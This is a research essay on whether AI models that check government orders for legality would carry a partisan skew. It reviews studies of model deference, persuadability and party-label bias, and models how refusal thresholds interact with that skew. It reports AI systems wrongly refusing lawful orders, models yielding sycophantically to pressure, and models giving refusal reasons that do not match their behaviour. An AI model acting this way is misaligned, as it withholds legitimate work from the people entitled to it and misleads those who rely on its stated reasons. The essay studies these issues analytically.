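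The GPS tracking result is evidence against rule-following. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court held that attaching a tracker to a suspect's car and monitoring its movements is a search, and the police normally need a warrant for a search. A model that relied on this case should have allowed less tracking than the public did, but the models allowed more. For traffic stops, the law sets no fixed time limit that a model could recall, and the models and the public differed by only three minutes.

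The answers to a fifth question about government power are also evidence against a general preference for the government. When asked how much a city could charge for a permit to demonstrate in a public park, the models tended to give lower fees than people did, usually $50, which favours the protesters.

All four questions on which the models were more permissive concern policing, criminal justice or immigration, where American conservatives have usually wanted the government to have more power. Patel and colleagues didn't ask how long a health department may close a church during an epidemic, or how long an environmental agency may shut a factory. Without questions like these, the results don't show whether the models favored the government itself or conservative policies.

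Patel and colleagues did not ask their human respondents about politics, and they say the sample may have leaned liberal, which would make an average model look conservative. They also did not design the questions to detect support for the government. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and a model that could reason or look up the statute might answer differently. On this evidence, the models probably know more law than the public does. A general tendency to side with the government is possible but unproven.

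### What uniform answers do to a lean

Patel and colleagues give clearer evidence that models agree with one another more than people do. Nearly every model answered 24 hours when asked how much notice a landlord must give before entering a flat. The models' answers also clustered tightly on car-safety spending, non-compete agreements and protest permits. Patel and colleagues say the models treated a standard as if it were a rule.

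Other studies have found similar consistency in more realistic tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases involving rape and violence, and the models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. Katz and Zamir also found far less variation among models than among people.

Consistency is usually a virtue in law, because two people in the same position should get the same answer, but a consistent answer can still be biased. If a hundred officials with different politics review a government's orders, their leans will partly cancel out, while a hundred copies of one model would tend to repeat the same lean. Using a second company's model as a check may help less than expected, since the 26 models in the reasonableness study came from six companies and still gave very similar answers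 to many questions.

In his lecture, Posner gave a related reason for wanting a person to decide cases that could go either way. He said people can then dispute the result. A uniform lean does have the advantage of being easier for researchers to measure than an erratic one.

### What general deference would do

If models do tend to accept the government's view of its powers, they would find against presidents of both parties less often, but their findings would not necessarily be more even between the parties.

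Suppose a left-leaning model reviews 100 contested orders from each party. Without deference, it finds 40 of the Republican orders and 20 of the Democratic ones unlawful. If deference halves both numbers, they fall to 20 and 10. The gap shrinks from 20 orders to 10, but the model still finds Republican orders unlawful twice as often as Democratic ones. If deference instead removes 15 from each number, they fall to 25 and 5. The gap is still 20 orders, and the model now finds Republican orders unlawful five times as often.

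Deference also lets more unlawful orders through, and the administration that issues more of them benefits more. In the earlier base-rate example, one administration issued 60 unlawful orders and the other issued 30. A judge that misses a fifth of them lets through 12 from the first and 6 from the second. A more deferential judge that misses half lets through 30 and 15, which is 18 more for the first administration and 9 more for the second, even though the judge defers equally to both.

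Deference could also have a political slant. Price argues that a rule against deference leans conservative, which implies that a rule in favour of it leans progressive, at least while progressives rely more on federal agencies. A model that deferred only on policing and immigration would more often help presidents who wanted to expand the government's powers in those areas. If a model defers to whoever seems to be asking, as the sycophancy experiments suggest it might, its deference depends on its instructions as much as on the law.

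For these reasons, deference is a poor substitute for impartiality. It might prevent many wrongful refusals, but a system deferential enough to prevent nearly all of them would hardly restrain the government.

### The choices that remain

In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, law professors Andrew Coan and Harry Surden give a more basic reason to doubt that a legal machine could be neutral, which they call the "law of conservation of judgment". They argue that anyone who interprets a constitution has to make moral and political choices, and that using an AI system only moves those choices to the people who train the model or write its instructions.

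The simplest example in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* (Coan and Surden, 2024) concerns the Third Amendment, which forbids the government to quarter soldiers in a private house in peacetime without the owner's consent. Coan and Surden asked ChatGPT and Claude whether it also prevents a state governor from moving in uninvited. ChatGPT said it did not, because a governor is not a soldier, while Claude said it did, because the amendment protects homes from government intrusion. ChatGPT had read the text literally and Claude had read it according to its purpose, though nobody had told them which method to use.

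Coan and Surden also asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to decide the questions from two major Supreme Court cases, one on abortion and one on race-conscious university admissions. Without instructions on method, both models followed the older precedents and upheld abortion rights and affirmative action. They did the same when asked to decide as liberal living constitutionalists, who think the Constitution's meaning develops over time. When told to decide as originalists, who look for the meaning it had when it was adopted, both models reached the opposite result on both questions.

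The models' default answers could reflect respect for precedent or a lean to the left. Either would produce the same answers, because the precedents in both cases were liberal. The experiment also shows a limit of formalism, since a model that follows precedent reproduces the politics of past decisions. A formalist that followed the Court's later rulings on abortion and admissions would reach conservative results. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, also dispute the claim that language models can reduce the role of judges' subjective choices.

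Moving a choice earlier can still be worthwhile. A developer who picks a method of interpretation years in advance doesn't know which party will hold the White House when the next emergency comes, so they would find it harder to favour one president than someone who picks a method for each order. Choosing early protects against switching methods to suit the party in power, though a doctrine effect would remain if the chosen method consistently helped one side. Coan and Surden's argument is strongest for hard cases, and they accept that models might eventually help with routine constitutional questions that precedent clearly answers.

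### How far an argument can move a verdict

Coan and Surden also found that the two models reversed themselves in every case when given standard counterarguments that any first-year law student could produce. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and some newer ones change position much less readily.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied hard cases on a larger scale, using 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the judges had disagreed. Four models, acting as advocates, wrote arguments for each side. Twenty model configurations then judged the cases, each reading the facts and one argument from each party. Because the advocates were assigned to sides at random, each should have won about half the time if argument quality made no difference.

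The stronger advocate won 58 to 71 per cent of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and more than 90 per cent of the time. The large commercial models were among the harder judges to sway, with the stronger side winning about 60 to 63 per cent of the time on average.

A good judge should do some of this, since a better argument may contain a better legal point. Suttle and Lillis found that advocates who had seen the arguments from the real case won slightly more often, which suggests that legal content played some part. The order of the arguments should not matter, but in a follow-up, reversing it changed the winner in 11 to 18 per cent of trials for the large commercial models and in up to 58 per cent for the others.

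An AI agent in a government department might see only one argument, a memo from the department's lawyers explaining why an order is lawful. Suttle and Lillis tested something similar by giving each model only the argument against the conclusion it had reached on its own. The large commercial models changed their answers in 7 to 19 per cent of trials, while one configuration of the open-weight Qwen3-32B did so in 93 per cent. When Suttle and Lillis also showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 its own earlier answer, it changed that answer in more than half of the trials, which they attribute to sycophancy.

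A persuasive memo would therefore push a model towards approval, and more strongly for an administration with better lawyers, whichever party it belonged to. Giving the model an opposing brief is one possible remedy. Suttle and Lillis did not measure political bias, but their results show that when judges themselves disagree about a case, models' verdicts can depend on things other than the law and the facts, which could include a political lean.

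### Which orders leave room for a lean

When an order breaks an explicit legal limit, a model's political lean has very little room to affect its judgment. If a president keeps an acting official in place for 400 days and no exception applies, a model would have to miscount or ignore the statute to approve it. The formalism experiments give no sign that a capable model would do so for political reasons. There is probably just as little room for lean with most other manifestly unlawful orders, and with routine orders that plainly fall within a statute.

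A model's political lean can affect its judgment much more when an order depends on a standard. The text doesn't settle whether a president has "cause" to dismiss an official or whether a threat is extraordinary, so the model has to judge. The lean also has more room when the wording is disputed, as in the tariff case, or when the model must choose between legal theories that favour different sides. The risk is greatest for a new order with few precedents, because the model has less law to follow and may rely more on what it has read about the policy or the president.

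Orders whose legality isn't settled by a clear rule are probably a small share of those a government gives. An AI agent that checks whether payments meet fixed eligibility rules might go months without encountering one. But they make up a large share of what the political parties take to court, since neither side has much reason to fight over a question that a clear rule has settled. A model could apply the law almost perfectly to thousands of routine orders and still show a political lean on the few that matter most to the two parties.

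## Whether the party in office changes the verdict on the same act

An actor effect, meaning a verdict that changes when only the president's party changes, would be the clearest sign that a model's lean works against one party's presidents. Researchers have looked for this effect much more in citizens and judges than in models. The human results are useful because models learn about presidents from what people write, and because they show how hard the effect is to prove from real cases.

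### Citizens before and after a change of president

In *Political Regimes and Institutional Support*, Reeves and Rogowski (2022) asked 841 Americans the same questions about presidential power in October 2016, when Barack Obama was president, and again in May 2017, when Donald Trump was. The handover roughly tested how changing the president's party affects people's answers. One question was whether the president has the right to enact policies that Congress has not voted on. The others were about appointing judges without the Senate's agreement and deciding how agencies carry out laws.

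| Share who disagreed that the president has the power to... | Democrats, 2016 | Democrats, 2017 | Republicans, 2016 | Republicans, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| make policy without Congress | 55% | 83% | 88% | 62% |
| appoint judges without the Senate | 55% | 85% | 89% | 65% |
| decide how agencies carry out laws | 18% | 53% | 55% | 31% |

Reeves and Rogowski stress how stable these views were. On making policy without Congress, 58 per cent gave the same answer both times, and only 14 per cent switched between agreeing and disagreeing. Majorities of both parties opposed that power under both presidents. But most people who changed their minds followed their party, and the shifts in the table are large. The overall figure moved only from 70 to 73 per cent because Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions.

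Obama and Trump differ in more than party, so some Democrats may have been reacting to Trump himself. The questions also asked what powers a president has in general, not whether a particular order is lawful. In *Exploring Citizen Assessments of Unilateral Executive Authority*, Braman gave participants an invented article about a proposed presidential action and varied what the experts in it said about the president's constitutional authority. Participants thought differently about whether the action was desirable and whether it was legitimate, so people seem able to separate those two questions. However, Ulrich found in a dissertation experiment that partisanship clouds people's judgment of a president who may be abusing his powers.

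### Judges and the public on two invented cases

Legal training may protect people from this. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, gave the same two legal problems to 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public.

In one problem, a group left reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve, and participants had to decide whether this broke a law against leaving junk or debris there. Half read that the group was helping immigrants, and half read that it was a construction crew. In the other problem, a police officer warned a family-planning centre that a job applicant was secretly an activist from the opposing side of the abortion debate. The centre was pro-choice in one version and pro-life in the other. Participants had to decide whether the officer had broken a confidentiality law if he did not know his disclosure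 was illegal.

The researchers measured cultural outlook, which in the United States is related to party but not identical to it. Among members of the public who favoured hierarchy and individualism, 77 per cent found that the immigrant-aid group had broken the law, compared with 41 per cent for the construction crew. Among those who favoured equality and community, the figures were 52 and 74 per cent. Averaged over both problems, the public's chance of finding a violation differed by 22 percentage points between sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants.

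Neither judges nor lawyers showed this effect. The judges' estimated shift was 5 points in the opposite direction, with a margin of error of 12 points. Yet the judges were as divided as the public over the risks of climate change and legal marijuana, so their training seems to have prevented political bias only when they were reasoning about law. This is the best evidence that a person can have strong political opinions and still keep them out of a legal judgment.

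The law students showed the bias only modestly less than the public did. GPT-4o followed precedent much as law students do in Posner and Saran's war-crimes experiment, but a model that resembles law students in this way may still not be neutral when the parties to a case are politically charged.

The result for judges has limits too. Most of them agreed on the answer to both problems even though the wording of the laws was ambiguous, so the experiment does not show what happens when competent lawyers disagree. Its margin of error is also so wide that it would not have detected a bias as small as the five-point loyalty effect that Epstein and Posner found in Supreme Court justices.

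### How federal judges divide over real presidents

In real cases about presidential action, federal judges often divide by the party of the president who appointed them. *District Court Reform* (2024), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, recorded who had appointed the judge who issued each nationwide injunction since 2001.

| Administration whose policy the judge blocked | Nationwide injunctions | From appointees of the other party |
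|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 6 | 3 |
| Obama | 12 | 7 |
| Trump, first term | 64 | 59 |
| Biden, to the end of 2023 | 14 | 14 |

Some counts for Trump's second term include the government's wins as well as its losses. Above the Law's *Rule by Lawsuit* (2025) covered 274 executive-order cases that reached a clear outcome in 2025. Judges blocked the order or a related agency action, at least in part, in 232 of them. Democratic appointees ruled against the order about 88 per cent of the time, and Republican appointees about 77 per cent.

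The New York Times found a far wider split on the appeals courts when it analysed more than 500 rulings from 2025 on Trump's second-term agenda. According to the ABA Journal's *Trump’s appellate judge appointees have voted overwhelmingly in his favor*, Trump's appointees to those courts voted for his policies 133 times and against them 12 times. Raw Story's *Experts sound alarm on Trump’s army of 'superstar' judges* gives the newspaper's figures for the other judges.

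In *Are Trump Judges Different?*, Klerman (2026) looked only at challenges to the second Trump administration's immigration policies, up to 24 August 2025, and separated the Supreme Court from the lower courts.

| Share of votes for the administration | Trump appointees | Other Republican appointees | Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals courts, all subjects, 2025 (New York Times, in Raw Story) | 92% | 68% | 27% |
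| District and appeals courts, immigration (Klerman) | 58% | 29% | 21% |
| Supreme Court, immigration (Klerman) | 67% | 78% | 17% |

In the lower courts, Klerman found almost no difference between Democratic appointees and the appointees of earlier Republican presidents. Trump's appointees did differ, and the younger ones accounted for nearly all of the difference. Trump appointees aged 55 or under voted for the administration 80 per cent of the time, and older ones 33 per cent. These percentages come from only 10 and 9 votes, so a few more cases could change them a lot. Klerman suspects that the younger judges hope for promotion to a higher court.

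#### Biased judges, different conduct or chosen courts

The appeals-court figures are the hardest to explain unless the judges' own preferences affected their rulings. All of these judges reviewed the same administration's policies, so even if many of the policies were unlawful, that cannot explain why one group upheld them 92 per cent of the time and another 27 per cent. The groups may have heard somewhat different cases, but probably not different enough to produce a gap of 65 percentage points.

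This shows that the appointing party matters, but not which judges were wrong or whether their votes depend on which president made the policy. A judge who reads the government's immigration powers broadly under every president would vote to uphold Trump's policies, and so would a judge who favours Trump. To tell them apart, we would need the same judges' votes on comparable policies of a Democratic president. The injunction counts include Democratic appointees blocking Trump's policies and Republican appointees blocking Biden's, but they don't provide this comparison because they leave out every case in which a judge refused an injunction.

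They also depend on where plaintiffs sued. ABA (2023), a report for the American Bar Association on "judge shopping", describes an examination of 19 suits that Texas filed against federal laws and policies in 2021 and 2022. Eighteen went to judges appointed by Republican presidents. Fifteen of those were in court divisions with only one or two judges, where a plaintiff can more or less pick the judge. If every suit against Biden's policies had followed this pattern and all judges had granted injunctions equally readily, the chance that all 14 injunctions came from Republican appointees would still have been nearly one in two.

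Plaintiffs did much the same when Trump returned to office. Lawfare reports that 16 of the 25 nationwide injunctions in the first 100 days of his second term came from the district courts in Maryland, Massachusetts and Washington, D.C. Democratic appointees made up between 73 and 100 per cent of the active judges on those courts. Across the country they make up almost 60 per cent of district judges, according to Brookings' *Paucity of vacancies slows Trump’s effort to reshape courts*. NewsNation's *Biden, Obama-appointed judges oversee bulk of Trump cases* counts 107 challenges in Washington, D.C., but that number is high partly because the federal government has its headquarters there.

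The remaining explanation is that the administrations acted differently. Executive Functions' *Problems With Universal Injunctions Against Trump’s Program?*, an essay from early in Trump's second term, treats the charge of bias as serious but discounts it for several reasons. One is that Trump signed about 96 executive orders in his first two months back in office, compared with 37 for Biden and 17 for Trump in 2017. Another is evidence that the White House was not sending its orders to the Justice Department for legal review, and that some contradicted the department's own published opinions.

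The Congressional Research Service counted three times as many cases with nationwide injunctions in Trump's first term as in Biden's. The number of executive orders alone doesn't explain the difference, because Trump signed only about a third more than Biden, 220 compared with 162. The policies also differed. More than half of the Trump cases concerned immigration, either directly or through conditions on federal funding, compared with 8 of 28 under Biden. Comparing the two totals therefore can't separate the effect of the president's party from the effect of the subject of his orders.

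Courts usually presume that officials have acted properly and told the truth, which lawyers call the presumption of regularity. *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) collects cases in which the administration's conduct since January 2025 gave judges reasons to stop presuming this. The collection supports the view that this administration acted differently, but it covers no other administration, so it can't show how others would have fared under the same scrutiny.

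All three explanations are probably partly right. Partisan hostility poorly explains why Republican appointees ruled against Trump's orders 77 per cent of the time, and the split on the appeals courts is hard to attribute to unlawful conduct. The court records can't show how judges would rule on the same order under a different president.

### Party labels and leaders' names in models' answers

Researchers can easily run that comparison on a model, and an early experiment on party labels came close to doing so. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) used 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. A typical one reads "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." The researchers presented each statement without a party and then as the position of the Greens, the centre-left Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party or the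 far-right Freedom Party. Four models, two versions each of ChatGPT and Llama, classified each statement as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration.

The same words received different ratings depending on the party label. Compared with no label, a Green label made a "positive" rating 13.9 percentage points more likely, and a Social Democratic label made one 6.7 points more likely. A Freedom Party label made a "negative" rating 17.2 points more likely, and the People's Party label had a smaller negative effect.

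In the original experiment, ten human coders rated the same statements, and only the Green and Freedom Party labels affected their ratings. Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party labels influence models more than people. They may be right that centrist labels matter more to models, but the comparison of effect sizes is shaky. Under the same statistical method as the human study, the Green label raises positive ratings by almost 46 points for the models, compared with 22 for people. Their more cautious calculation for the models gives the 13.9 points above. The models also answered far more consistently than ten different people would, and less noise tends to make an effect look larger in this kind of analysis.

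The experiment shows that a party's name can change how a model reads the same sentence. This doesn't necessarily mean the models were unfair, because a vague sentence about "objective" immigration policy probably does mean something different in a Freedom Party manifesto, and a reader who wants to know what the party intends should take that into account. Most legal questions give less reason to consider the party, because a statute's words don't change with the president's party. The four models are long out of date. Chen and colleagues' newer party-name tests had similar results, but most of the models they tested are also old.

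The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a more recent study, varied the leader. The board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. It asked them for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while the other five, including Britain, Japan and the United States, do not.

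The models refused 14 per cent of these requests for the permissive places and 34 per cent for the restrictive ones. Some of the reasons they gave did not match their behaviour. A model might refuse to write a flyer criticising Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, citing a general policy against criticising named world leaders, and then write the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles.

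The board also asked for yes-or-no opinions. The models refused about equally often for permissive and restrictive governments. When they answered, they were more likely to tell the user to support a permissive government and more likely to advise against protesting against a restrictive one, often because protest there could be dangerous. The requests came from Australia, where that reason is less relevant than it would be for someone protesting in Thailand.

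The study has 13,524 responses but only ten countries, so another difference between the two groups could explain part of the gap. It still shows that who holds power can change what a model will write when the request is otherwise the same. The models were gentler with governments that punish their critics, which is not a preference for the left or the right.

Neither study tested judgments of whether an official act was lawful, and neither compared a Democratic president with a Republican one. The Oversight Board's American requests named Trump but no Democratic president. No published experiment appears to have had a model judge the legality of the same order with only the president's party changed, so the third premise has not been tested directly. The surveys and party-label studies make an actor effect plausible, but the formalism experiments make a large one less likely.

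### Student loans and tariffs as a matched pair

Without such a test, one could instead ask a model about two real cases, one from each party, and see whether it treats them alike. The best candidates are President Biden's cancellation of student debt and President Trump's tariffs. Each president relied on a broadly worded emergency statute for an economic measure larger than any attempted under it before, and each lost 6–3 in the Supreme Court.

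Biden's administration relied on the HEROES Act of 2003, which Congress passed during the Iraq war mainly to help soldiers with student loans. In a war or national emergency, the act lets the education secretary "waive or modify any statutory or regulatory provision" that applies to federal student aid, so that the emergency does not leave borrowers worse off financially on their loans. Citing the Covid-19 pandemic, the administration planned to cancel up to $10,000 for most borrowers and up to $20,000 for those who had received grants for low-income students.

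A federal appeals court blocked the plan nationwide in 2022, and the Supreme Court struck it down in *Biden v. Nebraska* in June 2023. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that "modify" permits only modest changes and that the plan amounted to a new programme. Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, answered that the power to waive or modify "any" provision covers the provisions that require people to repay. She also thought the states that sued had no right to be in court.

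Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and based his tariffs on the power to "regulate" imports in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The majority held that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them.

Each pair of verdicts on the two cases has a principle that could support it.

| Loans | Tariffs | A principle that supports both verdicts | Justices who voted this way |
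|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | Unlawful | General words in an emergency statute don't authorise measures of this size | Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett |
| Lawful | Unlawful | A power over "any provision" reaches repayment, but a power to "regulate" doesn't reach taxation | Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson |
| Unlawful | Lawful | "Modify" means small changes, and presidents have more room in foreign affairs | Thomas, Alito, Kavanaugh |
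| Lawful | Lawful | Congress makes emergency powers broad on purpose and can take them back | None |

Rejecting both measures is the simplest position for a judge. But Congress presumably expects emergencies to be large, and a judge who demands especially clear wording for every large measure may ignore words that are in the statute.

A judge who allows the loan cancellation but not the tariffs can point to what each statute covers. The HEROES Act covers the rules for student aid, which include the duty to repay. IEEPA never mentions taxes, which the Constitution gives Congress the power to impose, while other trade statutes explicitly authorise duties and limit them. The judge still has to explain how cancelling $10,000 of debt only keeps a borrower from being worse off because of the pandemic.

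History supports the opposite combination. In 1971 President Nixon put a surcharge on imports, and a specialised appeals court later upheld it under an older statute that gave the president power to "regulate" importation. Congress used the same phrase in IEEPA two years after that ruling, so a judge could reasonably conclude that Congress knew how courts had read it. But a tariff is usually paid by an American importer, which makes it look more like a domestic tax than a matter of foreign affairs.

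No justice upheld both measures. A judge who always deferred to presidents in emergencies would have upheld both and, going by results alone, would have treated these two presidents more evenly than six of the nine justices did.

A model's answers to this pair therefore reveal little about its politics. Even a model that rejects both measures may only be reproducing the known outcomes, since both presidents lost. A justice's vote is also not always a good guide to how an AI agent should answer. Kagan thought the states could not sue, and a judge can vote to let a policy stand because nobody before the court has a right to challenge it, without deciding that the policy is lawful. An agent asked to carry out an order cannot avoid the question of lawfulness in that way.

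The two cases also differ in more than the party in office. One was a domestic measure that gave money to citizens, and the other was a foreign trade measure that took money from importers. Swapping the party within each case would remove these differences, preferably with invented statutes, since any model that can identify the real ones can also identify who was president.

### What models read about each president

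An actor effect in a model would probably come from its training text. Vallejo Vera and Driggers explain how this works for party labels. A model learns which words tend to appear together, so if a party's name often appears near descriptions of discrimination, the model will associate the two. It could learn to associate a president's name with illegality in the same way.

The amount of legal writing differs greatly between presidents. Every lawsuit over an executive order produces court papers and commentary, so an administration that faces more lawsuits will leave more text about its possible illegality. Just Security's *Litigation Tracker*, for example, is a searchable list of legal challenges to the Trump administration, and the collection by Goodman and colleagues had reached its fifth edition by October 2026. These projects don't prove that the training text is lopsided, because Biden's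 policies also drew much hostile legal writing. Nobody seems to have published a count comparing the volume and tone of legal writing about the two presidents.

Most of this text could be accurate and still cause a skew. Suppose a model's training text reports that 60 per cent of President A's challenged orders were unlawful, compared with 30 per cent of President B's, and the model uses each figure as its starting point for any new order by that president. The table shows the probability it would give that a new order is unlawful if it combined this starting point with the legal materials by the ordinary rules of probability.

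| What the legal materials indicate about the new order | President A | President B |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful, by 20 to 1 | 7% | 2% |
| Evenly balanced | 60% | 30% |
| Unlawful, by 20 to 1 | 97% | 90% |

The difference nearly disappears when the statute is clear but remains in full when the question is evenly balanced. Real models don't calculate like this, but the example shows why a name might hardly matter for a manifestly unlawful order and matter a lot for a contested one.

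Commentary is a poor guide to a president's record, even if that record is some evidence about whether his next order is lawful. Lawyers write about the orders that look legally vulnerable and ignore the hundreds of routine ones, so a model that learns from commentary would overestimate how often both presidents break the law. The error would be larger for the president who attracts more commentary.

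Tone could add to this or reduce it. The Executive Functions essay, for example, grants that judges appointed by Democrats may be biased against Trump but argues that his administration has been careless about the law. A model could learn either association from it. Articles that attack the judges might even lead a model to treat rulings against Trump as less reliable, which would push its verdicts in his favour.

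Xu and colleagues' result for OLMo is still the best evidence that such text affects legal answers, but it concerned documents about the disputes themselves. Their experiment did not test whether what a model has read about a president's old orders affects its answers about a new order.

The date a model's training text ends may also matter. By Above the Law's count, judges in 2025 blocked the administration's actions at least partly in 85 per cent of cases, mostly at an early stage. Appeals courts ruled for the administration about half the time over the whole year, according to the New York Times analysis. Training text that ended in the spring of 2025 would mainly cover the administration's defeats, while text that ended a year later would also cover the appeals that reversed some of them. Two versions of the same model could then give different verdicts on a new order from the same president,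 although neither the law nor the developer's intentions had changed.

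## How a small skew changes which orders are refused

A model's political lean may skew its legality judgments against one party's presidents without ever changing what the model does. The fourth premise, that the skew does change its actions, depends largely on the system's threshold, meaning how sure it must be that an order is illegal before it refuses. No published experiment appears to have measured this effect in a working system, but a simple mathematical model with invented numbers shows how a threshold and a skew interact.

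### A threshold and a small shift

Suppose an AI system scores every order for how illegal it looks and refuses any order that scores above a threshold. Suppose also that all the orders are lawful, so every refusal is a mistake. The scores follow a standard normal curve, which is bell-shaped and has an average of 0, with about two-thirds of scores between −1 and 1. A skew then adds 0.2 to the score of every order from the disfavoured party.

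With a threshold of *t*, the system refuses a share 1 − Φ(*t*) of the favoured party's orders and a share 1 − Φ(*t* − 0.2) of the disfavoured party's, where Φ(*x*) is the share of the curve below *x*.

| Threshold | Refused, favoured party | Refused, disfavoured party | Extra refusals per 1,000 orders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 58% | 79 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 16% | 21% | 53 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.6% | 13 | 1.6 |
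| 2.5 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 5 | 1.7 |

*The last two columns use unrounded percentages.*

A high threshold makes wrongful refusals rare but increases the ratio between the parties' refusal rates. The skew changes the outcome only for orders that would otherwise have scored just below the threshold. At a threshold of 0, it adds 79 refusals per 1,000 orders to the 500 that would have happened anyway. At 2.5, it adds fewer than 5 to a baseline of only about 6.

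A critic could therefore correctly say that the system refuses one party's lawful orders 70 per cent more often than the other's. The developer could reply, also correctly, that it carries out about 99 per cent of both parties' lawful orders. The ratio is the better measure of how unequally the system treats the parties, but the number of extra refusals better shows how much the skew obstructs a government.

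A shift of 0.2 is small, but it is larger than the loyalty effect that Epstein and Posner found in Supreme Court justices. That effect, 66 per cent against 61, would be a shift of about 0.13 on this scale.

The ratio widens because the normal curve falls steeply at its edges. If high scores thinned out more gradually, the ratio could stay the same or even shrink as the threshold rose. The other result depends less on the curve's shape, because raising a threshold can never increase the number of refusals under any curve.

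### Manifest and contested illegality

A rule that AI systems should refuse only manifestly unlawful orders sets a high threshold for refusal. American military law already applies a similar rule to soldiers.

An order to a soldier is manifestly unlawful if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would know it is illegal, according to Just Security's *Unlawful Orders and Killing Shipwrecked Boat Strike Survivors*. This test is narrower than asking whether any competent lawyer would see the illegality. The Defense Department's Law of War Manual gives the example of an order to fire on shipwrecked people. In 1921 a German court convicted submariners who had fired on the lifeboats of a Canadian hospital ship. The court accepted that subordinates can normally assume an order is legal, but held that everybody knew it was illegal to fire on lifeboats.

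One contested order was to take the anthrax vaccine, which a soldier at Fort Bragg refused in August 2000. He argued that the vaccine was not approved for protection against inhaled anthrax, so the army needed his consent or a presidential waiver. In October 2004 a federal judge accepted that argument in another case and ruled the compulsory programme illegal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe #1 v. Rumsfeld*. The Defense Department paused the vaccinations but still believed the programme was lawful, as CIDRAP reported in *Court ruling again stops anthrax shots for US soldiers*. The highest military court later still upheld the soldier's conviction. Chief Judge Gierke wrote that the law presumes military orders to be lawful, and that the federal judge had not considered this presumption. The soldier's sentence included thirty days' confinement and a bad-conduct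 discharge.

The same court had explained in *United States v. New* (2001) how narrow the duty to disobey is. An army medic had refused to wear United Nations insignia for a deployment to Macedonia, partly because he thought President Clinton had misled Congress about the mission. The court upheld his conviction. It said the duty applies only to an order to commit a crime so far beyond the commander's power that there is "no rational doubt" about its illegality. It also declined to decide whether the deployment was lawful, so an AI agent that relied on predicting court rulings would have had no ruling on that question to predict.

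#### What a manifest-only rule would achieve

Under the soldiers' rule, an AI agent would have carried out the vaccination order, and it would have collected President Trump's tariffs until the courts stopped them. It would rarely refuse an order wrongly, and the skew would make such refusals only slightly more common.

The rule would not remove the skew, though, because the system itself has to decide which orders are manifestly unlawful. The skew could make a contested order look like an obvious violation. In the model, the system makes this mistake with the 1.1 per cent of the disfavoured party's lawful orders that score above 2.5.

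The formalism experiments suggest that a lean has little effect where the law is clear. If so, the real ratio at a high threshold may be smaller than 1.7. But if the system gives a lawful order a very high score, it has already badly misjudged that order, so the skew may not disappear there.

Models seem able to recognise the most clearly unlawful requests. Hernandez Delgado describes a 2025 experiment by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, who gave eight models 322 requests designed to elicit violations of the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the requests, and the best refused more than 98 per cent. She calls this ability fragile and warns that it may not last through long conversations or highly autonomous work. The requests were overtly unlawful, so the results don't show how the models would treat a contested order, or how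 often they would refuse a lawful one.

#### Whether a machine needs the soldiers' rule

The soldiers' duty is narrow partly because they can't be expected to look up the law. At the trial of another submarine crew in 1945, the British court's legal adviser said that no sailor can carry a library of international law with him. A language model with a search tool has something close to that library, so it could reasonably have a duty to refuse any order that any competent lawyer would see as illegal, even if an ordinary person might not. An order to keep an acting official in place for 400 days is one example.

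The other reason given in *United States v. New* still applies. The court objected that the medic wanted to substitute his own judgment of legality for that of his superiors and the government. A developer who tells a system to refuse contested orders asks it to do the same.

In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard consider whether military robots might have an even wider duty to refuse orders, including those that breach the laws of war less obviously or merely appear immoral. A political lean would have the most influence under a test of immorality, because models told to decide by what is just tend to set legal rules aside.

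### One model in many agencies

In the threshold model, officials' opposing leans can even out wrongful refusals between the parties without reducing the total. If half of a government's officials add 0.2 to Republican orders and the other half add 0.2 to Democratic ones, then at a threshold of 2.5 they would wrongly refuse about 0.85 per cent of each party's lawful orders. A single language model that adds 0.2 to one party's orders would wrongly refuse 1.1 per cent of that party's lawful orders and 0.6 per cent of the other's, which is the same total if the parties issue equal numbers of orders.

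Agencies that share a model are also more likely to all make the same mistake together. Suppose ten agencies receive the same lawful order from the disfavoured party, and each has a 1.1 per cent chance of wrongly refusing it. If ten officials decide independently, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one refuses and almost no chance that all ten do. If all ten agencies use one model that answers identically, there is a 1.1 per cent chance that they all refuse. The average number of refusals is the same in both cases, but a president can work around one reluctant agency much more easily than ten. Copies of a model with different instructions would sometimes disagree, so a real government would probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

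Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalizing how a shared model removes the benefit of many decision-makers. According to *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025), monoculture can lower the overall quality of legal decisions even if the shared system is more accurate than any single alternative.

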